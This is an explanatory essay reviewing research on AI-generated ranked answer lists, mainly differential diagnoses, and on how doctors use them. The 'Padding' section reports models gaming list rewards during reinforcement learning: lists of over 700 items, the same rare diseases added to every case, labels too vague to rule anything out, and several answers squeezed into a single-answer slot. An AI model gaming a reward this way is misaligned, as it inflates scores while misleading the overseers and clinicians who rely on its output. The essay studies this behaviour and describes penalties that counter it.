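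These figures also show that Gemini's first choice did not get worse. A right answer below first place scores at most one-half, so top-1 accuracy can't be lower than twice the mean reciprocal rank minus the coverage. The first item is therefore right at least 49% of the time, which is no worse than the single answer, so an overseer who reads only the first item of such a list loses no accuracy.

Weaker models can have trouble with the list format. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, got 43.2% right when it gave one answer, but its lists included the right answer only 40.0% of the time. Asking for written reasoning before the list lowered accuracy even for some stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 62.7% to 26.9%, but more than half of its replies with written reasoning contained no readable list, so formatting failures explain much of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about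 three percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini gained three.

### Training a model to write lists

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in two ways. In imitation training, a larger model wrote example answers, the researchers discarded the wrong ones, and the small model learned to reproduce the rest. In reinforcement learning, the small model wrote its own lists and received a reward for each. One reward was 1 if the right answer appeared anywhere on the list. Another was 1/*r*, as in mean reciprocal rank. A third also used 1/*r* but had a language model judge which item was right, so a correct answer in different words still counted.

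| Training | Right answer on the list | Mean reciprocal rank | Average items | Right with one open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 33.1% | 2.4 | 43.2% |
| Imitation of lists | 48.9% | 41.9% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| Imitation of multiple-choice answers | 57.7% | 39.7% | 141.7 | 48.0% |
| Reinforcement, 1 if listed anywhere | 56.6% | 40.3% | 5.9 | 19.0% |
| Reinforcement, 1/*r* | 61.6% | 44.9% | 17.0 | 21.9% |
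| Reinforcement, 1/*r* with a judge | 60.9% | 48.7% | 4.5 | 30.4% |

Reinforcement learning with a judge produced the best lists, which were short and had the highest mean reciprocal rank. The model trained to imitate lists kept writing them even when the question called for one answer, so it scored about 1% in the last column. Reinforcement learning carried over better to other formats than imitation did, as Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude, but all three models in the table that learned from list rewards still gave fewer correct single answers than the untrained model. A better judge seems to prevent most of this loss. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge during training, single-answer accuracy rose from 30.4% to 43.2%, and the lists were almost as good as before.

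Grading lists against an exam question's single official answer can also understate their quality. For 1,149 of the questions, the researchers had other answers that experts considered valid. The researchers had marked 43 lists wrong that contained one of these answers.

### Padding

The highest coverage in the same study came from lists too long for anyone to use. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B, another small model, included the right answer 71.6% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its lists averaged more than 700 items.

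A reward for coverage encourages padding because extra items carry no penalty. Adding a candidate with a 2% chance of being right raises the expected reward by 0.02. Under the 1/*r* reward, the same candidate in fourth place still adds 0.005. Some of the padding was repetition, perhaps because the models had become less likely to produce the token that ends a reply. Padding can also appear without a list reward. One model trained on single open answers received a reward if the right answer's text appeared anywhere in its reply, and it learned to put several answers in the space for one.

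An obvious remedy is to shrink the reward as the list grows. Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied it by

max(0, 1 − λ(*L* − 1))

where *L* is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.3, a list of two keeps 70% of its reward, a list of three 40%, and a list of five nothing. In the scan example, the 1/*r* reward would then average 0.45 for "benign" alone, 0.42 for two items and 0.26 for three, so the best list has one item. That is roughly what happened. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5 7B's lists averaged 4.7 items and included the right answer 55.0% of the time. With λ at 0.3 they averaged 1.2 items and included it 28.6% of the time. Even at 0.1, they shrank to 1.5 items and 36.0%.

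Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a gentler penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter model on pathology cases. If the right diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *L* items, the reward is

e^(−*i*/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−*L*/τ))

The possible rewards for the positions in a list add up to 1, so each added item lowers the possible reward for all the others. With τ at 0.8, the setting for a first list before test results arrive, the possible rewards in a three-item list are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06, from first position to third.

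In theory, this reward also favours a single answer, because its expected value is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities and can't exceed that of the top candidate. In the scan example, it is 0.45 for one item, 0.42 for two and 0.40 for three. But these differences are small, and after training on 959 cases the model still listed several diagnoses. Its lists averaged 7.4 items, compared with 9.6 under a reward of 1 for any hit, and contained the right diagnosis slightly more often (64.8% compared with 62.4%).

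Hua and colleagues also found padding that counting the items would not catch. Models added the same rare diseases to every case, which would occasionally produce a match, and used labels so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward if a diagnosis contradicted the facts, for example by naming a disease that the patient's sex rules out. To detect vague labels, they compared them with the incorrect alternatives that doctors had recorded for the same case. A label that matched both the correct diagnosis and most of these alternatives was too broad to count. An overseer can apply the same test to any list by checking what each item would rule out.

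### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri and colleagues avoided the length problem by fixing the number of answers, *K*, at three in their main experiments. The reward is the number of answers that are correct:

reward = Σ 1[*aᵢ* is correct], for *i* from 1 to *K*

If only one answer can be right and the three are distinct, the expected reward is the probability that the right answer is among them, which is 0.90 for the scan. Without a penalty for repeats, a model that wrote "benign" three times would get three points whenever benign was right, an average of 1.35. Puri and colleagues therefore cancel the whole reward if any two answers are the same.

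A second version of the method adds a probability *qᵢ* for each answer and subtracts a Multi-Brier penalty, which is the Brier score averaged over the list:

penalty = (1/*K*) Σ (*qᵢ* − 1[*aᵢ* is correct])²

Suppose the AI gives the scan probabilities and the patient turns out to have an infection. The penalty is (0.45² + 0.70² + 0.15²)/3, or about 0.24, so the reward is about 0.76. As with a single answer, the average penalty is smallest when every stated probability matches the true one.

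The researchers tested the method on three tasks. The first, DDXPlus, consists of patients' symptoms and histories, each with a set of plausible diagnoses as the reference. The second was the trivia questions with missing paragraphs that Damani and colleagues had used for RLCR. The third was short programming problems. The table gives results without probabilities. The first number in each cell is a score for correct answers in a set of three, and the second is top-1 accuracy.

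| Task | Trained on one answer, run three times | Trained on one answer, asked for three | Trained on three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.42 |
| Trivia with missing information | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.19 |
| Programming | 0.98 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.35 | 1.35 / 0.49 |

Puri and colleagues call the first number coverage. Their formula divides the number of correct answers by the length of the list, but their results table describes an average count, so the unit of the gain on DDXPlus is unclear. Neither definition gives the share of cases with the right answer on the list.

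On DDXPlus, the list improved, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. The middle column suggests that asking for three answers caused the drop, since the model trained on one answer also fell to 42% when it had to write a list. Training on three answers then improved the rest of the list without making the first answer any less accurate. This differs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first choice did not get worse, so an overseer shouldn't assume that the top item matches the answer the model would have given if asked for only one.

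The gain in programming, from 29% to 49%, is large but partly reflects a weak baseline, since the original model reached 34% without extra training when it had to write three programs. The method also overstates variety because it counts programs as different whenever their structure differs. In the paper's example, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. If that approach were flawed, an overseer looking for an alternative would get little from the second of these. Listing answers together does save computation. On DDXPlus, three answers in one reply took a little over half as many tokens as three separate replies.

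The Multi-Brier penalty made the probabilities on DDXPlus much better calibrated, cutting the ECE of the first answer from 0.16 to 0.01. But the probabilities hardly helped to tell correct first answers from wrong ones. The first answer's Brier score was 0.24, and giving every first answer a probability of 43%, the average accuracy, would have scored 0.245.

On the trivia questions, the model's three probabilities tended to add up to 100%, leaving no residual, even though the right answer was among the three in fewer than 30% of cases. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, against 0.13 for the model trained with RLCR on one answer. Puri and colleagues attribute the missing residual to a habit that training did not overcome. The incentive to break the habit can be very weak. In the scan example, dropping the 10% residual and scaling up the other numbers would add only about 0.001 to the average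 penalty.

One DDXPlus case shows how such a list can mislead. A 61-year-old man was coughing up blood and had chest pain and a fever. The model listed pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. The reference contained nine plausible diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The model's top diagnosis was therefore wrong by the reference, and its probabilities added up to 100%, leaving none for the other seven diagnoses, which included a lung tumour.

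### Reproducing a doctor's full differential

A list can contain the right diagnosis and still omit others that a doctor should rule out. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), by Rao, Esmail and colleagues at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, tested whether 21 models produced complete lists. It used 29 published teaching cases, each of which moves from a differential diagnosis (the list of possible conditions) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. Mass General Brigham announced that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had the full information. They failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time in many cases, and 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, reports that every model failed that often.

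The scoring explains much of this contrast. The questions are select-all-that-apply, and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently. It will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ of the time, or 20%, and so fail 80% of such questions. The models' accuracy across all question types was between 81% and 90%. In a statistical comparison on that accuracy scale, differential diagnosis scored 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

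Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. Their failure rate can't establish this, because a list with one diagnosis too many counts the same as a list with one too few. The rate also doesn't depend on the order of the list, and a list that omits one minor possibility fails even if the true diagnosis is at the top. The differential comes before the test results in each case, so some of the gap reflects missing information. The study did not compare the models with doctors, who might also fail often under these rules.

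The researchers also left reasoning settings off wherever a model offered a choice. Models optimised for reasoning still averaged 0.76, against 0.67 for the others, on a composite score for all stages of the case. Turning reasoning on might have raised the scores further, but evidence from another study suggests that it would not have helped much with missing alternatives.

*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) tested four recent open models on the opening histories of 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It compared the models' lists of up to seven diagnoses with the diagnoses that doctors had considered in the published cases, typically about eight per case. Five separate lists together included only 30% to 35% of the doctors' diagnoses. Turning on the models' reasoning raised the share of listed diagnoses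 that matched the doctors' from about 20% to between 23% and 26%. But the share of the doctors' diagnoses that the five lists included rose slightly for one model and fell for the other three.

For these percentages, a diagnosis counted only if it received the same code in a medical dictionary as the doctors' version, and the model had to find the code itself. A plausible diagnosis that the doctors hadn't mentioned received no credit. The figures are therefore better for comparing settings than for judging how good the lists are.

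Le Bronnec and Yokota also had the models write five lists in sequence, each time showing them their earlier lists and asking for different but plausible diagnoses. In seven of eight configurations, this recovered fewer of the doctors' diagnoses than five independent lists did. The share of listed diagnoses that matched the reference fell to between 9% and 15%. An overseer who wants more alternatives will therefore usually do better by asking the original question again in a new conversation than by asking "what else could it be?"

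### Results on newer models

Rao and colleagues ran their tests during 2025, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are no longer the strongest available. By contrast, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, outperformed physicians on several clinical reasoning tasks.

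Newer models still sometimes list the right diagnosis without putting it first. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), a study of hospital records for poisoning patients, found this in GPT-5.1, as McDuff and colleagues had in GPT-4. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* (2026), a systematic review of oral pathology, found that when a model's first choice was wrong, the reference diagnosis was often still in its top three or five.

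Such cases become rarer as first answers improve. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each named the right disease first in 36 of 40 cases, so a list could help in at most four. Claude's five-item lists included the right diagnosis in some of the four cases where its first answer was wrong.

Results were far worse on a much larger set of rare diseases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested seven language models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best model ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser, an established program that can rank genetic diseases by how well they match a patient's recorded features. A doctor who suspects a genetic disease may therefore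 get a better ranked list from a specialised program than from a general language model.

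## Do lists of alternative diagnoses help doctors?

A list that contains the right diagnosis helps only if the doctor reading it picks that diagnosis. Researchers have compared doctors who receive a list with doctors who don't, and in several simulations the list raised doctors' accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. In other experiments, including one with 1,204 real patients, it made no clear difference. The results seem to depend heavily on whether the list contains the right diagnosis, and perhaps on when the doctor sees it.

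### Premature closure

Lists are usually defended as a way to prevent premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too early and no longer considering others. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that Graber and colleagues analyzed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found faults in the doctor's thinking in three-quarters of them, most often premature closure. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* sorted errors into seven types, and premature closure was among the three most common. It was also among the three biases that stood out when physicians looked back on their own mistakes for *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* cites an estimate of over 7 million diagnostic errors a year in US emergency departments, about 5% of all visits.

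These studies start from errors, so it is hard to tell whether premature closure caused them. Suppose doctors settle on a diagnosis at once in 90 of 100 cases and get 9 wrong, and think longer about the other 10 and get 3 wrong. Early decisions account for 9 of the 12 errors, even though only 10% of early decisions were wrong, compared with 30% of slower ones. The endocrinology study also cites evidence that a lack of diagnostic skill, such as trouble interpreting images, may cause premature closure, and a list of alternatives may not help a doctor who misreads a scan.

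Watching doctors as they work gives better evidence. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, trainee doctors who stuck to their first idea took longer to reach a diagnosis and were more likely to stop considering alternatives too soon. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which general practitioners (GPs) thought aloud. Those who didn't mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end. They may have been weaker diagnosticians in other ways, so a stronger test is to give doctors the missing hypothesis and see whether they do better.

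### Writing a list and receiving one

Doctors already write differentials, or lists of possible diagnoses, in their notes. Some give reasons, while others only list names. Sheline, Leonard and colleagues (2025) compared the two styles in the records of 884 children who had returned to an emergency department within 10 days of a first visit. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a research summary from the University of California, San Francisco, they matched 303 children whose doctors had given reasons for or against each diagnosis with 303 similar children whose doctors had only listed the diagnoses. Doctors made a diagnostic error in 16.5% of the children whose notes gave reasons and 27.4% of those whose notes did not.

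This association doesn't prove that writing reasons prevents errors. A doctor with a clear case or a quiet shift may find it easier both to write a reasoned note and to get the diagnosis right, and matching can balance only factors that the records contain. The study also covers only children who came back, so it leaves out any who avoided a second visit because good reasoning led to correct treatment. Since every doctor in the matched pairs wrote some kind of list, the result can't show whether a list is better than none.

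*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 90 medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group gave only a final diagnosis and was right 49% of the time. Another group had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered, and was right 53% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Their lists contained the right diagnosis in 69% of cases. In at least 16% of cases, these students had thought of the right diagnosis but chose another, which is an error in weighing the diagnoses rather than premature closure.

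Other students also received a printed list of 17 causes of breathlessness. They were right 75% of the time when the list contained the right diagnosis and 43% when it didn't. The names on the list seem to have helped far more than the exercise of considering alternatives. Similarly, Scott and Crock (2020) reviewed several kinds of diagnostic checklist and found that only those naming possible diagnoses made doctors' differentials more complete.

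### When the list appears

Doctors form their first few hypotheses within seconds, and these guide which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. A program that relies on the doctor to enter the findings therefore works from information the doctor has already filtered. The doctor must also choose to consult it. In one hospital trial of such a program, junior doctors sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time.

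*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether showing a list earlier would work better. In the study, 297 GPs in England diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In each case, a more common illness could explain some of the symptoms, such as a chest infection in a patient who had a blood clot in the lung. One group worked without a list. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses, which stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, before asking any questions. The third group first committed to a diagnosis, then saw the possibilities that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their diagnosis.

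GPs without a list were right 63% of the time, those with the early list 69% and those with the late list 65%. GPs with the early list made about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients than those without a list. The early list didn't make them ask noticeably more questions or take longer, so it may have changed which questions they asked or how they interpreted the answers.

Only the early list did significantly better than no list, but this is weak evidence that timing matters, because the gap between 69% and 65% could be due to chance and the lists also differed in content. The early lists were unusually good, averaging 17 items and always containing the right diagnosis, whereas even Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists missed it on almost a third of exam questions. Their items were in random order, so the trial tested them as reminders of what to consider rather than as ranked lists.

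The 2017 study by Kostopoulou and colleagues used actors as patients and a program that listed possible diagnoses, most common first, as soon as the GP entered the patient's complaint. The 34 GPs diagnosed correctly in 49.5% of consultations without the program and 58.3% with it. They always used the program in their second session, but practice is unlikely to explain the improvement because they didn't get better during either session. The program also led them to record about 12 symptoms and signs per patient during the consultation, compared with fewer than two without it, which may also have helped.

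The gains have not carried over to real emergency departments. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025), four Swiss departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, a program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. The researchers counted a patient as at risk of a poor diagnosis if the patient died, needed unplanned care or had a change of diagnosis within 14 days, or was unexpectedly moved to intensive care within the first day. By this measure, 18% of patients were at risk in both groups (100 of 559 with the program and 119 of 645 without it).

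Junior doctors in this trial saw the list only after taking a history and examining the patient, when they probably already had a favourite diagnosis. That would fit the argument for showing lists early, but no group in the trial saw the list early. The measure was also rough. Consultants who reviewed a sample of the patients it flagged found a missed opportunity in only 54%, so many of the counted events had little to do with the diagnosis. The results are statistically compatible with either a fall from 18% to roughly 14% or a rise to about 23%. In both periods, a junior doctor discussed every case with a consultant, so any benefit from the list had to come on top of a second human opinion.

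### What doctors take from an AI's list

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 written cases, with two minutes for each. The cases used histories that an AI system had gathered from real patients. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers made sure that this list would often be wrong, and it contained the right diagnosis in exactly eight of the cases. All the physicians wrote down up to three diagnoses for each case.

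The physicians who saw the AI's list included the right diagnosis 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who didn't. The direction of the difference depended on whether the list was correct. When the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it got 84% of cases right, compared with 73% for those who didn't. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it got 31% right, compared with 39% for the others. The trial was small, and neither of these two differences is statistically significant. If both are real, such lists raise average accuracy only if more than about 42% of them contain the right diagnosis, the point where the 11-point gain and the 8-point loss cancel out.

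In 15% of the cases where physicians saw a list, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from that list. The rate was 25% for interns and 9% for senior physicians. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, compared how many diagnoses matched the AI's list among physicians who had seen it and those who had not, to separate copying from coincidence.

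Of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the list, 70.2% were on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who didn't see it. So the list probably accounts for about 15 of every 100 diagnoses, and the physicians would have written most of the others anyway. The list influenced their first choices least, raising matches by 10 points, and their third choices most, raising matches by 19. Many physicians seem to have used it to fill the lower places. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were still on the list, again about 15 points more than for physicians who didn't see it.

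Harada and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and only five of the physicians were interns. Interns may have followed the list more because most of them reported reading it soon after the case, while most residents and senior physicians reported making their own differential first. This complicates the argument for showing lists early, because the interns were also misled most often, although inexperience may explain both why they read the list early and why it misled them.

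A more recent trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), measured over-reliance in live conversation. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o, using cases chosen to be difficult. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

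Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was right 57.0% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without, a difference that chance could explain. The physicians without the assistant had no reference works or search engine either, so the gain over normal practice may be smaller. The trial also doesn't show whether a list works better than a single AI answer, which Spitzer and colleagues tested in another 2026 trial.

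The assistant also ran during the other 120 consultations with its output hidden from physicians, which provided a baseline for over-reliance. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. At the baseline rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. The gap of about 17 points is close to the effect that Harada and colleagues found, but it too could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point decrease in matches to a 37-point increase.

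Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. This probably overstates the contrast, because they measured a case's difficulty by how often physicians without the assistant got it wrong. A case that those physicians did badly on by chance was counted as hard, and the assistant then appeared to help.

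### Doctors with the AI's list and the AI alone

An AI's list of diagnoses can help a doctor improve their own list and still be better than the doctor's improved version. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested a Google model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025). For each case, two of the study's twenty experienced internists each wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works. The other could also question the AI, starting with a request for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

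| Who made the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using the AI | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AI alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

With the AI, doctors listed the correct diagnosis seven percentage points more often than they did after searching, but ranked it first only one point more often. Some of the larger gain may come from longer lists, since doctors listed an average of 7.6 diagnoses with the AI and 6.9 after searching.

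In at least 7 of every 100 cases, the AI's own list had the right diagnosis and the list of the doctor using it did not. List length explains part of this gap too, because the AI always had ten places to fill. But the doctors could also have listed ten diagnoses, and they had scans and tables of test results that the AI never saw. They evidently rejected some correct suggestions, which is under-reliance. These averages don't separate the cases in which the AI's list was wrong, so we can learn little from them about over-reliance. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and their 2023 model is now far behind the best ones.

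### Pooling lists from doctors and AI

A program can combine the doctors' lists with the AI's, instead of leaving each doctor to decide which of the AI's suggestions to adopt. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, using 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on written cases. They had 40,762 differentials from physicians and asked each of five language models for five ranked diagnoses per case. They used a medical dictionary to match different names for the same condition. Each diagnosis then received 1/*r* points from every list that contained it, where *r* was its rank on that list, as in mean reciprocal rank. The pooled list ranked the diagnoses by their total points.

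Suppose two doctors and an AI each give two ranked diagnoses for a scan like the earlier one, and the patient has cancer. All three put cancer second, but each puts a different diagnosis first.

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Infection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflammation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign growth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cancer comes first in the pooled list although nobody ranked it first. If each of the three had given only one answer, three wrong diagnoses would have tied and cancer would not have been on the list. Pooling works here because the three made different mistakes. If Doctor B had also ranked the AI's first choice, a benign growth, first, that diagnosis would have scored 2 and beaten cancer.

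Zöller and colleagues also multiplied each contributor's points by a weight based on accuracy in a separate set of cases. A contributor gained more weight for being right when others were wrong. With three contributors, being the only one to get a case right added two-thirds to the weight, and being right along with everyone else added nothing. Weights can also do harm. In the example, the AI's wrong first choice would win if the AI had more than twice each doctor's weight.

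Adding one physician's list improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the model that missed it least often did so in 34%. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. Both actually missed it in about 24%, so they tended to miss the same hard cases. Still, at least one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone. When models were wrong, they agreed with each other more often than with physicians, so a physician's list adds more variety than a second model's.

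The best model gained least from a physician's help, and today's much stronger models may gain even less. The cases were also written summaries that an editorial board had selected, and the board may have left out the rarest and hardest ones. Nobody used a pooled list to treat a patient.

Pooling also requires contributors to work separately, but language models are easily swayed by a doctor's list. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, with and without a doctor's differential, and told the models to do their own analysis. The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's list in 65.8% of runs when the models hadn't seen it and 93.5% when they had. A misleading differential that lacked the right diagnosis made the models include that diagnosis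 less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. A doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into the prompt may therefore get it back looking like an independent second opinion. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tried it.

Doctors, too, stay independent only if they answer before seeing the AI's ranked list, which conflicts with the case for showing them suggestions early. The early lists in the 2014 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues posed less risk to doctors' independence because they were broad reminders in random order, based only on the patient's background and main complaint. A clinic could show such a reminder at the start, have the doctor write a ranked list after examining the patient, and only then reveal the AI's list or pool the two. None of these studies tested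 that sequence.

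## Which format best helps people reject a wrong answer?

The trials described so far compared doctors who received an AI's list with doctors who didn't. Testing whether a list works better than a single answer requires giving both formats to similar overseers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Radiologists who read one answer with a step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, and those who read a list usually accepted its first item even when that item was wrong. But the AI made different mistakes in different formats, which could explain much of the result.

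### A trial with 101 radiologists

Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI, 24 to see a single answer with little or no explanation, 30 to see five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and 23 to see one answer with a step-by-step explanation. A February 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote all the outputs, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

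Compared with working without AI, the step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, the single answer by 5.0 and the list by 2.5. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step explanation also beat the single answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7, and chance would rarely produce gaps this large. The pattern was similar for general radiologists and for specialists on cases from their own field. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

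Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's. When the AI gave a list, they used its first item for this comparison. Where the table gives a range, one end is for cases in which the AI's explanation was correct and the other is for cases in which it was not.

| Format | Cases with a wrong first answer | Followed it when wrong | Followed it when right | Accuracy compared with no AI |
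|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 of 20 | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 7 of 20 | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% | +2.5 points |
| One answer with step-by-step explanation | 4 of 20 | 30% | 91% to 94% | +12.2 points |

On these figures, radiologists with the list were more than twice as likely to make an error by following the AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a step-by-step explanation lets doctors check the AI's reasoning against what they know, while a list encourages automation bias, partly because it can seem to cover every possibility.

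### Different errors for different groups

The conclusion depends on the groups having received comparable advice, but the advice differed in accuracy. GPT-4 wrote a separate output for each format, and its first answer was right in 65% of cases when it gave a list, 75% when it gave a single answer and 80% when it gave a step-by-step explanation.

That difference alone could produce the gap between the list and the step-by-step explanation. If radiologists accepted 90% of right first answers and corrected 25% of wrong ones whatever the format, final accuracy would be 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.25, or 67.25%, for the list, and 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 77%, for the step-by-step explanation. That gap is 9.75 points, and the gap in the trial was 9.7. The two rates are invented, but any correction rate between 20% and 30% gives a gap of 9 to 10.5 points. Under the same assumptions, though, the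 single answer would be 6.5 points ahead of the list, and in the trial it was only 2.5 points ahead, so the radiologists can't have behaved quite identically across formats. The list group may have gained a little from the second item, which was the right diagnosis in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

The over-reliance figures have a related problem. They come from seven wrong first answers in the list group, five in the single-answer group and four in the step-by-step group, and some errors are more tempting than others. In one case, an artery was pressing on the bowel and blocking the stomach's outlet, and a diagnosis that named only the blockage counted as wrong. If the AI's first item was a near miss like this, many radiologists would have given the same answer without seeing the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues could have used their group without AI to measure how often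 unaided radiologists gave the same wrong diagnoses, as a baseline much like the one Cusacovich and colleagues used. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 63% to 80% is due to the list.

Spitzer and colleagues compared the groups on cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists with the list were right in 95.8% of these cases, those with the step-by-step explanation in 94.0%, those with the single answer in 89.6% and those without AI in 77.6%. So the step-by-step explanation had no advantage over the list when the AI was equally accurate in both formats.

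The AI was almost certainly right in all the matched cases, though, so they can't show whether lists are just as good for catching errors. The four percentages fit a set of eight cases (95.8% is 230 right answers out of 240, for example). If the AI had been wrong in even one of the eight, a group that follows most wrong first answers could hardly have reached 95.8%. The matched cases do show that radiologists accept good advice about equally well from a list and from a step-by-step explanation.

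All the differences between the formats must then come from the other 12 cases, and subtraction gives the results there. Compared with radiologists who had no AI, the list group did about 8 points worse on these cases, the single-answer group did about the same, and the step-by-step group did about 9 points better. The AI's first answer was right in five of the 12 cases in the list format, seven in the single-answer format and eight in the step-by-step format. The radiologists therefore did better when the AI's advice was more accurate, as one would expect if the format made little difference. But the results would look the same if lists made people worse at rejecting errors, because the list group also had the most errors to reject.

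### The adjusted analyses

Spitzer and colleagues anticipated the objection that accuracy differed between formats. They say they let it vary on purpose, because in practice a doctor who asks for a different format also gets different answers. This is reasonable for deciding which prompt to give GPT-4, but it doesn't help us find out which format makes an overseer better at noticing mistakes.

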